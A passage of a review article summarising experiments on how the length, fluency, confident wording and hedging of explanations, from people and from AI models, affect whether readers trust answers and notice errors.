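It is uncertain whether technical content from other sciences has the same appeal. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, asked whether the effect extends beyond psychology. Weisberg, Hopkins and Taylor (2018) report in *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* that people in a study of six fields preferred explanations with irrelevant language from the next more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of a biological phenomenon. The preference was strongest for neuroscience in explanations of psychology. But Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, could not reproduce this broader preference in three preregistered experiments, some of which used identical materials. They suggest that the effect was weaker than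 researchers had thought and may be changing over time.

### A meaningless equation

Mathematics can impress readers in the same way. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) recruited 200 American adults online who said they had a postgraduate degree and had read research reports. Each person rated the quality of two real research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing among foragers in the Torres Strait and the other about how a criminal record affects job applications. Eriksson added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, containing an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. The equation's symbols did not correspond to anything in either abstract.

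| Field of degree | People | Average advantage of the abstract with the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 points |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 points |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 points |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 points |

Unlike Wood and colleagues, Eriksson found a significant difference between groups (*p* = .006), which supports the claim that background matters. The published averages and standard deviations give a gap of 7.9 points between the humanities and social science graduates and the mathematics, science and technology graduates. The 95% interval is roughly 1.5 to 14.3, so the direction of the difference is fairly secure but its size is uncertain.

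The abstracts came from anthropology and sociology, so the social scientists in the sample were presumably more familiar with the subject than the engineers. They were still in the group that the equation impressed, because spotting the problem required mathematical knowledge. Experience of reading research did not help either, as the effect was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 reports as among those who had read 10 to 100.

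An equation with undefined symbols is a reason to think less of an abstract, but even the mathematically trained group did not clearly rate it lower. Their average of −1.3 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They may have skipped the equation or forgiven one odd sentence. Eriksson did not test anyone's mathematical skill and acknowledges that something else about the groups could explain the result.

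### Repeated falsehoods

Repetition makes a statement easier to process without changing its wording, so it is a cleaner way to study fluency than adding neuroscience or equations, which change an explanation's content. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) covers 182 studies of how repetition affects belief, with 31,184 participants.

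Fazio and colleagues tested their two models of memory and fluency on students, who first read statements and rated how interesting they were. The students then judged whether these statements, mixed with new ones, were true. Some were claims that most students would recognize as false, such as that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. Afterwards a multiple-choice test showed which facts each student knew, so the researchers didn't have to rely on a general measure of expertise.

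Repetition made false statements seem truer even to students who later picked the correct answer on the test. These students had the knowledge but sometimes failed to use it, which Fazio and colleagues call knowledge neglect. Knowing the answer did not fully protect students from the effect of repetition, although a higher rating doesn't mean that a student came to believe the statement.

People can also learn to distrust repetition without knowing the facts. In an experiment with 4,947 people reported in *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect*, repetition increased belief much less when most of the statements were false than when most were true. Most people who saw mostly false statements showed no increase, and there were signs that some believed a claim less after seeing it again. This suggests that novices who can't check an explanation can still protect themselves by considering how often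 its source is wrong, if they have some way to find out.

### A polished lecture

Professionals can enjoy a talk that makes no sense. In *The Doctor Fox Lecture*, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) had an actor play "Dr. Myron L. Fox", an invented authority on the mathematics of human behavior. They coached him to lecture warmly and expressively on applying game theory to the education of physicians, mixing jokes with contradictions, invented words and conclusions that didn't follow. Eleven psychiatrists, psychologists and social-work educators heard him in person. Another 11 mental health professionals and 33 educators and administrators watched a recording.

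Most answers on the feedback questionnaire were favorable. Listeners generally said the lecture was well organized and had made them think. One claimed to have read Fox's publications, and none exposed the hoax.

The Fox lecture supports a narrower conclusion than the one people often cite it for, that style fools experts. The listeners were experts in mental health or education, and probably few of them knew any game theory, so most were novices on this subject. No comparison group heard the same nonsense in a flat voice or a sensible lecture in the same lively one. The credentials, jokes and delivery were combined, so any of them could have produced the ratings. The questions were also mainly about the lecturer's performance, and a listener could find Fox stimulating without accepting any of his claims.

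### Confident speakers who make mistakes

A mistake lets listeners judge whether a speaker's confidence was justified. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, asked people to judge witnesses in a legal case. Confident witnesses seemed more credible when there was no evidence of an error. When people learned of an error, a witness who had been sure of the mistaken detail lost more credibility than one who had expressed doubt about it, and the doubtful witness could then seem more credible.

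Tenney and colleagues explain this by calibration, which is how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy. A witness who is unsure about the detail that turns out to be wrong has shown some ability to tell accurate memories from inaccurate ones, so listeners can give more weight to what that witness is sure about. When a witness who was sure of everything turns out to be wrong about something, listeners can't use the witness's confidence to judge which other claims to trust.

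Judging whether a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy takes mental effort. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* (2011), Tenney, Small and colleagues compared adults with children aged five and six. Both groups used confidence and accuracy to judge a speaker, but only the adults also found speakers less credible when their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Adults had more trouble making this judgment while doing another task. Someone who reads an AI explanation while doing other work might therefore notice an error and still trust its confident tone as much as before.

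Overconfidence also harms a speaker's reputation less when it is hard to tie to a specific claim. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (2019), Tenney, Meikle and colleagues had people evaluate possible advisers and collaborators, some of whom were overconfident. Overconfidence helped candidates at first, whether they expressed it in words or through their manner. After people learned how the candidates had performed, they thought less of those who had been overconfident in words than of cautious ones. They still preferred candidates who had only looked confident, except when the confident manner was clearly tied to a specific claim that turned out to be false.

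This result suggests that confident tone works differently from length and fluency in written explanations. A writer who says "The answer is definitely linear momentum" is claiming to be certain, and a reader who learns the right answer can hold the word "definitely" against the writer. Length and fluent prose don't indicate how certain the writer is, so they might continue to impress readers after an error that would have discredited an explicit statement of certainty, though Tenney and colleagues did not test this.

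In the witness experiments, the researchers revealed the error to every participant. A novice reading an AI explanation may never get this feedback.

### From human sources to AI

The best of these experiments isolate a cue, which is not possible in ordinary conversations with an AI. Weisberg and colleagues wrote the padding and assigned it at random, so they could attribute a difference in ratings to it. Fazio and colleagues could do the same for repetition.

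But none of these experiments presented an AI as the source of the explanations, and people may draw different conclusions from the same words when a machine writes them. Readers who know how easily a language model produces long text may give less weight to length than the students in Wood and colleagues' experiment did, but those who think of a chat assistant as a well-informed person may give length just as much weight.

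## Experiments on the length and fluency of AI explanations with general readers

Researchers can measure the probability a language model assigns to each possible answer, which they cannot do with a human speaker. Steyvers and colleagues compared this probability with what readers believed after seeing the model's explanation. They then varied the explanation's length and how certain it sounded.

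### What the model computed and what readers believed

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 a question with four options and recorded the probability that the model would write A, B, C or D next. They rescaled the four probabilities to add up to 1 and took the highest as the model's confidence in its answer. Trivia questions have no listed options, so they had GPT-4o mini write a short answer. They then asked the model whether that answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" relative to "false" as its confidence.

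The researchers picked 336 to 350 questions for each model, spread across the range of confidence, so the models made many mistakes. GPT-3.5 got 55% of its questions right, PaLM 2 50% and GPT-4o mini 63%.

The researchers recruited 301 Americans online and showed each one 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, but not its probabilities. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right. On the multiple-choice questions, they then chose their own answer.

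Most participants were novices in these subjects. Their median estimate of how they would score on similar multiple-choice questions ranged from 30% for high school physics to 45% for high school world history. Guessing would score 25%. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer was right 39% of the time.

In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations. The participants' discrimination between right and wrong answers was about 0.59 or 0.60 for all three models, where 0.5 is chance. The models' own probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Participants also tended to be overconfident. With GPT-3.5, their stated confidence differed from the actual share of right answers by an average of 26 percentage points, compared with 10 points for the model's probabilities. The default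 explanations conveyed little of the information in the probabilities about which answers were doubtful.

### Longer explanations

In the second experiment, 60 people read explanations from GPT-3.5, 60 from PaLM 2 and 59 from GPT-4o mini. The explanations used the same nine combinations of length and certainty as those for the cart question. The researchers set no limit for the long explanations and told the models to use as few words as possible for the short ones. The rest were bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The long explanations had a median of 64 words for PaLM 2 and 95 for GPT-4o mini. For both models, the median was 24 words for the short explanations and nine for the bare statements.

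Participants were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short explanations, and least confident in those with bare statements. The Bayes factor was 25 for the difference between long and short explanations, and over 100 for the difference between short explanations and bare statements. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the data would be if a difference existed than if none did, so it measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.

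The extra text did not help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Their discrimination averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements. The Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

The models wrote the long and short explanations separately, so the texts differed in more than length. For example, GPT-3.5's short, unsure explanation of the cart problem ended by giving a different answer, linear momentum, as the correct one. Participants may have trusted some short explanations less because of their content. Trusting an answer more because it comes with reasons is not obviously a mistake, but if the reasons had been informative, participants should have become better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

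Each text expressed high, medium or low certainty regardless of whether the answer was right. These statements raised or lowered participants' estimates in ways unrelated to correctness, which may have hidden a small improvement produced by the reasons.

Longer answers can also contain more evidence. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people judged factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses had at least two citations, two facts and two statistics, while sparse ones had one citation, one fact and at most one statistic. The odds that people changed sides were about 2.4 times as high with detailed responses as with sparse ones. But citations and statistics are reasons to believe something, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of length. The AI was also right about every factual claim, so the experiment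 could not measure overreliance.

### Certainty that follows the model's confidence

In Steyvers and colleagues' second experiment, how certain an explanation sounded strongly affected participants' confidence in the answer. They were most confident when the explanation began with "I am sure", less confident with "I am somewhat sure" and least confident with "I am not sure". The Bayes factor for the difference between each level and the next was over 100 with every model.

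Confidence labels can also affect how accurate people think an answer is. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people rated the accuracy of chatbot answers 3.77 on average when a label showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. Average ratings for correct and incorrect answers differed by the same amount.

Steyvers and colleagues then simulated what would happen if the wording followed the model's own confidence. For GPT-3.5, they assigned the "not sure" wording to answers with a confidence of up to 0.65, "somewhat sure" to those between 0.65 and 0.75, and "sure" to the rest. They kept only the judgments from the second experiment in which the wording happened to fit this rule. The table shows discrimination, and its last column is calculated from the other three.

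| Model | Model's own probabilities | Readers, default explanations | Readers, matched wording | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the thresholds that worked best on the same data. Across all the thresholds they tried for GPT-3.5, discrimination averaged 0.649, which is still better than with default explanations. They also ran an experiment with 81 people in which the models rewrote their default explanations to sound either more or less confident, so more of the content stayed the same. Matching the wording to the model's confidence gave discrimination of 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2.

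The wording was now informative about the AI model's probabilities, so it made sense for participants to rely on it. They did not need to get better at checking physics or history. In the log-odds model, the wording now counted as evidence, which it had not before.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve, and a novice who learns that an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one.

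### Adding explanations and sources

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured acceptance of right and wrong answers separately. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. One participant said that the more explanation ChatGPT gave, "the more I would be able to rely on it".

To test this on a larger scale, the researchers showed 308 Americans answers from an invented assistant named Theta. They used 12 two-choice questions based on facts in two *National Geographic Kids* books, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Fewer than half of pilot participants had answered each question correctly. The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong one was.

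Each participant saw eight questions, one for each combination of whether Theta's answer was right or wrong, whether it came with a one-paragraph explanation, and whether it came with three links to sources. The last column of the table shows the average of two shares, the share of right answers that participants accepted and the share of wrong answers that they rejected.

| Theta's response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
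|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

When participants saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, probably because Kim and colleagues had picked questions whose wrong answer sounds more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both. Averaged over responses with and without sources, the increase was about 9 percentage points for right answers and 7 for wrong ones, and the difference between these increases was not significant.

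Participants' ratings of the explanations show why. When there were no sources, participants thought Theta justified its wrong answers about as well as its right ones, rating the justifications 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7, respectively.

Sources had a different effect. When shown without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Only 119 of the 308 participants clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Careful people may have been more likely to click, which could explain some of this gap. The links were real and relevant to the question, which is not always true of links from AI systems.

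Some explanations contained mistakes that a novice could find. One supported the claim about Brazil by giving its population as 213 million and South America's as 430 million, but those figures make Brazil's share about half, not two-thirds. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. Participants accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers that came with self-contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (*p* = .002).

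ChatGPT produced the contradictions by chance, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. But the result suggests that extra text can sometimes help novices by giving them more opportunities to notice inconsistencies, although about seven in ten still accepted the answer.

### Ease of reading

Fluency is harder to isolate than length, and researchers seldom vary it alone. One study kept length and a standard measure of readability roughly equal, although it compared AI answers with human ones. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, later published in *NEJM AI*), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 medical questions and doctors' replies from the website HealthTap. They had GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four physicians judged the accuracy of its answers. An answer counted as low in accuracy if most of the physicians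 rated it "maybe" or worse, so not all of these answers were plainly wrong.

The study had 300 participants in three experiments. In the first, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer and were right about half the time. The ratings below come from the second, in which 96 people judged answers without knowing their source. A higher reading-ease score means the text is easier to read.

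| Source of the answer | Average words | Reading-ease score | Ease of understanding (1–5) | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 43.6 | 20.8 | 4.58 | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy | 40.0 | 30.4 | 4.48 | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 46.9 | 24.6 | 3.97 | 81% | 3.85 |

Participants trusted the accurate AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and rated the less accurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. The doctors' answers were slightly longer, so length cannot explain this. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly in reading ease, but participants found the AI's answers easier to understand.

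The reading-ease score may not reflect what made the doctors' answers harder to follow, because its formula uses only the length of words and sentences. Some of their answers also had spelling mistakes and broken grammar, and one began "2 difficulties with: this question." The AI's smoother prose could therefore have made its answers seem more trustworthy. But participants also rated its accurate answers as more complete, and the study doesn't show whether smoothness or completeness explains the trust. GPT-3 answered each question once, so its accurate and inaccurate answers were also about different medical problems.

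Physicians did not share the participants' preference. Six who rated the answers without knowing the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI's answers and the doctors'. Three other physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower, which may reflect a bias against AI.

*Lost Before Translation* (2026) provides less direct evidence about fluency. People read texts about artificial sweeteners either in their original form or after AI models had repeatedly passed them on. They found the later versions more credible, whether the original was hedged or assertive. The process had polished the prose but had also made hedged language more assertive, so either change could explain the result. People's stated intentions seemed to change less than their opinion of the text. Similarly, in the neuroscience research, irrelevant brain findings raised ratings of an explanation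 more than agreement with its conclusion.

Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came closer to holding content constant. Their AI assistant argued against experts' advice on the budget for an invented flood barrier, using the same arguments with all 407 participants. Some participants got greetings, praise and emojis, and some got explanations with analogies from their own work or hobbies. Either addition made the assistant less persuasive than a plain, neutral version.

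Neither the length nor the readability of the assistant's answers predicted how much it persuaded people. However, Yazan and colleagues had given the assistant a fixed template, so its answers may have been too similar in length to show an effect.

### Arguments from AI and from people

Direct comparisons of AI and human advisers show large differences in how persuasive they are. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. They then discussed some of the questions in a text chat with an adviser, who argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant.

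People ended up agreeing with GPT-5 in 83% of trials and with human advisers in 65%. Even on the first question, participants who disagreed with their adviser came to agree with GPT-5 83% of the time and with human advisers 50% of the time.

The two kinds of adviser differed in many ways, so this gap does not show that people fall for long or fluent text. GPT-5's messages had a median length of 237 characters, compared with 56 for people's. GPT-5 used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for people, and also used more analogies and flattery. When defending the right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, while GPT-5 did so in about 5%. Of those who talked to GPT-5, 94% later guessed that it was an AI, so their beliefs about AI could have affected how much they trusted it.

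A participant might have agreed with GPT-5 because its message was long, read smoothly, sounded sure or contained a correct calculation. These features varied together, so researchers cannot tell how much each contributed to the 18-point gap. Comparing GPT-5 only with people who wrote long messages would not solve the problem, since those people may also have known more. In a cleaner test, researchers would write four versions of each argument (long and smooth, long and clumsy, short and smooth, short and clumsy), keep the claims and the stated certainty the same, and use all four for both right and wrong answers.

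Jones and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in their third experiment, with 420 students. On the final question, the AI argued against a correct answer that the student had been very sure of. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw only a message stating that the other answer was correct. Of the students who had the conversation, 42% accepted the wrong answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the message.

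Conversation may also have made students more likely to accept true answers. When students disagreed with the AI on earlier questions, where they got no feedback, they accepted 81% of its true answers and 48% of its false ones after a conversation, compared with 25% and 32% after bare messages. The AI's arguments seem to have helped students tell which answers were right. But for any one student the AI was either always right or always wrong on these questions, so its track record may have contributed to the difference.

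In the fourth experiment, the researchers varied whether the adviser was right on the final question. Participants agreed with human advisers 65% of the time when the advisers defended the right answer and 33% when they defended the wrong one (*p* = .001). They agreed with GPT-5 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = .060). Being right did not help human advisers significantly more than it helped GPT-5 (*p* = .27), so the experiment does not establish that correctness affects agreement less when the adviser is an AI.

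An exploratory analysis of 677 disagreements between participants and AI advisers, from all four experiments, found that the AI persuaded participants more often when it was right (81%) than when it was wrong (71%, *p* = .011). This gap grew with participants' initial confidence, from a model-estimated 1 percentage point or so for people who were 50% confident to about 17 points for those who were 90% confident. Most of the increase came from participants whose first answer was correct, who were much harder to persuade when they were more confident. Confidence is only a rough sign of knowledge, but we would expect this pattern if knowing the answer offers some protection against wrong advice.

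Without that knowledge, people need another way to find out that an AI is unreliable. When students in the third experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, 67% accepted the final wrong answer from an AI that had always been right before, compared with 21% when its previous four answers had all been wrong. When students never learned the right answers, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

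## Experiments on confident and hedged wording in AI explanations

Steyvers and colleagues showed that readers believe an answer more when the explanation sounds confident. Confident wording might also keep people from noticing mistakes in the reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding flaws to AI explanations and then varying how certain they sounded.

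### Confident wording around flawed reasoning

Each of 800 American participants saw one item, which contained a picture, a short description of an everyday situation, an AI's step-by-step reasoning (written by GPT-4), and the AI's verdict on whether the behavior was morally acceptable. Park and colleagues counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority view of annotators in an existing dataset. Unlike the cart question, these moral questions can't be settled with a formula.

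The researchers left some of the reasoning intact and introduced one of three errors into the rest. They removed a step that the verdict depended on (omission), reversed an earlier claim (contradiction), or added a detail that was in neither the picture nor the description (invention). They then used GPT-4 to insert hedges ("might", "perhaps"), neutral markers ("likely", "suggests") or confident markers ("definitely", "it is evident that"). The three wordings differed in length by only 1.5 tokens on average, so this experiment separates tone from length better than most.

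Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments without human review. They reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with neutral wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Tone barely affected agreement or trust. In the first version of the paper, average agreement differed between tones by at most 0.19 points on a seven-point scale, and trust by at most 0.11.

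The kind of flaw mattered much more than the tone. The last column gives the paper's overall figures, which differ slightly from the averages of the other two columns.

| Reasoning | Error reported, correct verdict | Error reported, incorrect verdict | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | 15.5% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 39% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 69% |
| Invention | 51% | 78% | 66% |

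In the first row, every report of an error is a false alarm. False alarms were almost seven times as common when the verdict was incorrect, which suggests that some people took their disagreement with a verdict as a sign of bad reasoning. People who agreed with the verdict missed more real errors.

Most people missed the omissions. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some may have thought the missing step was too obvious to state. The general wording of the question may also have contributed. An AI judge given the same question caught 31% of omissions, but after the researchers gave it definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79% without raising more false alarms. They did not test whether the definitions would also help people.

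### Worse at finding errors, or less willing to report them

Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses error detection. They describe the rates for each tone as averages over the three kinds of flaw, but the numbers show that clean reasoning is in there too. The first version of the paper split the rates by verdict:

| | Correct verdict | Incorrect verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | 36.4% | 61.5% |
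| Neutral wording | 38.3% | 62.3% |
| Confident wording | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| Average of the three tones | 35.3% | 58.6% |
| Average of clean reasoning and all three flaws | 35.3% | 58.8% |
| Average of the three flaws only | 45.7% | 69.3% |

The average rate across tones almost exactly matches the average that includes clean reasoning and is about 10 points below the average for flawed reasoning alone, so the rates mix correct detections with false alarms. A lower rate could mean that confident wording made people worse at telling flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, or less willing to report errors in general.

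Confident wording could reduce error reports by raising people's threshold for reporting or by weakening their ability to detect flaws, and signal detection theory shows how hard it would be to tell these effects apart. Suppose that with neutral wording people report an error in about 58% of flawed items and 15% of clean ones, for an overall rate of 47%. If confident wording lowered the overall rate to 40.5% by changing only the threshold, people would report errors in about 50% of flawed items and 11% of clean ones. If it did so by changing only their ability to detect flaws, the figures would be about 49% and 15%. The main difference is four percentage points in the false alarm rate. With 800 participants spread evenly, only about 67 people saw clean reasoning in each tone, so chance alone could produce a difference of 11 points in either direction.

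The paper also reports that confident wording lowered the rate at which people caught every kind of flaw, by up to 10 points for omissions. People therefore missed more real errors and didn't just raise fewer false alarms. But this could happen either because they read less closely or because they read just as closely and hesitated to call a confident writer wrong, so the data don't establish that confident wording "suppresses scrutiny".

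The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw percentages give a 95% interval of about −2 to 15 points for the gap between neutral and confident wording, although Park and colleagues report a significant effect from models that account for the scenario, the verdict and the type of error. The order of hedged and neutral wording reversed between the two versions of the paper, so there is little reason to think hedging made people more alert than neutral wording did.

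To measure how often real explanations use confident or hedged wording, the researchers had an AI judge look for certainty markers and hedges in the output of six models. In the revised paper, certainty markers appeared in 35% to 50% of outputs, depending on the model, and hedges in 24% to 48%. In the first version, which used older models, certainty markers appeared in 23% to 36% and hedges in only 4% to 9%. Newer models may therefore use the two more evenly. But some prompts asked for an explicit statement of certainty, so these counts may not reflect ordinary answers.

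### What a hedge does to acceptance

In September 2023, researchers tested hedging as a remedy for AI answers that sound too sure. They asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use the internet. One group worked without AI. The others also saw answers from an AI search engine that was right on four of the eight questions. For two of these groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in general terms ("It's unclear, but it seems..."). The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so the hedges were unrelated to whether the answers were right.

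People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% for people who saw no hedges. They were also more accurate, scoring 72.8% compared with 63.9%. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. People without AI scored 74.2%, so first-person hedges only offset most of the harm from an AI that was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the model-estimated share of each kind that people followed in the two groups that saw hedges.

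| Type of hedge | Right answers, no hedge | Right answers, hedged | Wrong answers, no hedge | Wrong answers, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 56.4% | 48.0% |
| General | 94.8% | 83.1% | 67.2% | 52.0% |

Hedges lowered acceptance of both correct and wrong answers. Converting the acceptance rates into *d′*, a measure of how well participants told the two apart, gives about the same score with first-person hedges as without them (1.29 and 1.26) and a lower score with general hedges (0.91, down from 1.18). Participants became more cautious but no better at telling which hedged answers were wrong, and caution helped because half of the answers were wrong.

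With a more accurate AI, the same caution would do harm. A general hedge cost 11.7 points of acceptance on right answers and saved 15.2 on wrong ones. If *p* is the share of answers that are right, hedging everything raises accuracy only when

15.2 × (1 − *p*) > 11.7 × *p*,

which means when the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. For the first-person hedge, the limit is about 74%. If people reacted in the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the general hedge would lower their accuracy by 9 points and the first-person hedge by about 2. A developer who adds "I'm not sure" to every answer would thus be helping the users of a poor model and hurting those of a good one.

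This calculation leaves out what people do after they read a hedge. In the first-person group, people reported searching the internet for 34.1% of the hedged answers and 23.0% of the others. In a preliminary experiment on answers with citations, expressed uncertainty also made people check more often, and it reduced acceptance mainly when the cited source did not match the answer. A hedge can therefore be useful even when it contains no information, provided that readers have the means and time to check.

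### Hedging the right answers

Hedges would do less harm if they appeared mostly on wrong answers. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how much this would help. Their 210 participants read recorded exchanges in which a person described a puzzle piece and an AI placed one, then judged whether the AI had picked the piece the person meant, usually without seeing the board.

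With the AI's original messages, participants accepted 78% of the wrong placements and did no better than chance at telling right placements from wrong ones, scoring 0.50 on the pairwise measure that Steyvers and colleagues used. In another condition, the researchers added a precise description of the chosen piece and hedged the placements they knew were wrong. Participants then accepted 36% of the wrong placements and still accepted 74% of the right ones.

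No real system could hedge this way, because it would have to know which of its placements were wrong. Poelitz and colleagues therefore also placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which they measured by asking it how likely each piece was to be the intended one. This measure scored only about 0.55 at separating wrong placements from correct ones, and many hedges were attached to correct placements. Participants responded to these misplaced hedges much as they did to well-placed ones, and their acceptance of the correct placements dropped from 87% to 49%.

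The hedges that models produce unprompted are not much better. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. In the log-odds model, a hedge should count as ln(11.1/24.7), or −0.80, and no hedge as only +0.17. A reader who starts out 50% sure an answer is right should drop to 31% after a hedge but rise only to 54% without one. Hedges from these models therefore deserve some attention, but an unhedged answer deserves hardly any extra trust, because three-quarters of the wrong answers were also unhedged.

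*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes an experiment with medical questions in which showing uncertainty for each token raised participants' agreement with the AI but did not help them find its errors. Some participants complained that they didn't know where the uncertainty values came from.

### Warnings about every answer

Chat assistants also display general warnings, such as "AI can make mistakes". Such a warning hedges every answer equally, so it cannot help users decide which ones to doubt. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) examined whether more detailed warnings are more helpful to people seeking health information. Of their 500 participants, 116 saw only the generic warning. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing a risk and giving an example of a bad answer.

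The cards lowered average trust in AI for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (*d* = −0.45). Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks. One participant already knew that AI could be inaccurate but wrote, "I did not know how convincingly it could be presented as facts".

The researchers had also expected the cards to make people more confident in deciding when to rely on AI. Average confidence was 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without them, not a significant difference. Many participants concluded that they should verify important information, but few said what they would verify or how.

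People who did worse on a two-question test of how language models work started with the highest trust, and the cards lowered their trust the most. Only people who did well on the test became more confident about when to rely on AI. However, someone could do well on it without knowing any medicine. Zhou, Tu and colleagues did not measure whether participants followed right or wrong advice, so lower trust could have led to better choices or just to less use of the AI.

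### Why tone changes some judgments and not others

Tone has its clearest effects when people have little other information. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual participants hard geography questions, such as the capital of Kiribati, and only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer themselves. In all five languages tested, they relied heavily on confident openings and less on hedged ones. The same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than on its English equivalent, perhaps because Japanese speakers hedge routinely, so a hedge signals less doubt.

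Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain answers, with no marker of certainty, even more than on confident ones. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, similarly found that people relied heavily on answers with or without expressions of certainty. The measured effect of confident wording therefore depends on what researchers compare it with. A large difference in reliance between "I am sure" and "I am not sure" may come mostly from the hedge. Park and colleagues' neutral wording included words like "likely", so their confident version removed mild doubt as well as adding certainty.

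The effect of tone also depends on what is measured. Steyvers and colleagues asked for the probability that an answer was right, on questions that most participants couldn't answer, and tone had a strong effect. Park and colleagues asked whether people agreed with a moral verdict, which most adults can judge for themselves from a picture and a description. Agreement with correct and incorrect verdicts differed by more than two points on the seven-point scale, whatever the tone. Tone did affect answers to the question about errors, which was harder because people had to follow an argument step by step. The result for moral verdicts gives little reason to expect that novices would distinguish correct from incorrect answers about physics or medicine as consistently across tones.

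Lack of knowledge does not explain everything, however. *When Should I Trust This?* showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about plant care, basic physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Few of them are likely to have known the right dose, yet the small effect of confidence signals on perceived accuracy was not significantly larger for that question than for the other two. Most of these signals were labels or percentages next to the answer, which people may find easier to ignore than wording inside it. In interviews for the same project, people interpreted such signals differently. One person thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so there was no need to check again.

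The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. Trust fell by 1.42 points on average when the answer was wrong and rose by 0.45 when it was right. Confident errors reduced trust in the chatbot more than tentative ones did, as Tenney and colleagues had found with human witnesses, but the difference was small compared with the effect of learning that the answer was wrong. A study that measures trust only after such feedback could therefore miss most of the influence tone had while people were still deciding what to believe.

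## Experiments that give experts and novices the same AI explanations

Most participants in the experiments so far were novices. Testing whether knowledge protects people from persuasive explanations also requires experts. Two studies included both groups, one using photographs of skin and the other photographs of birds.

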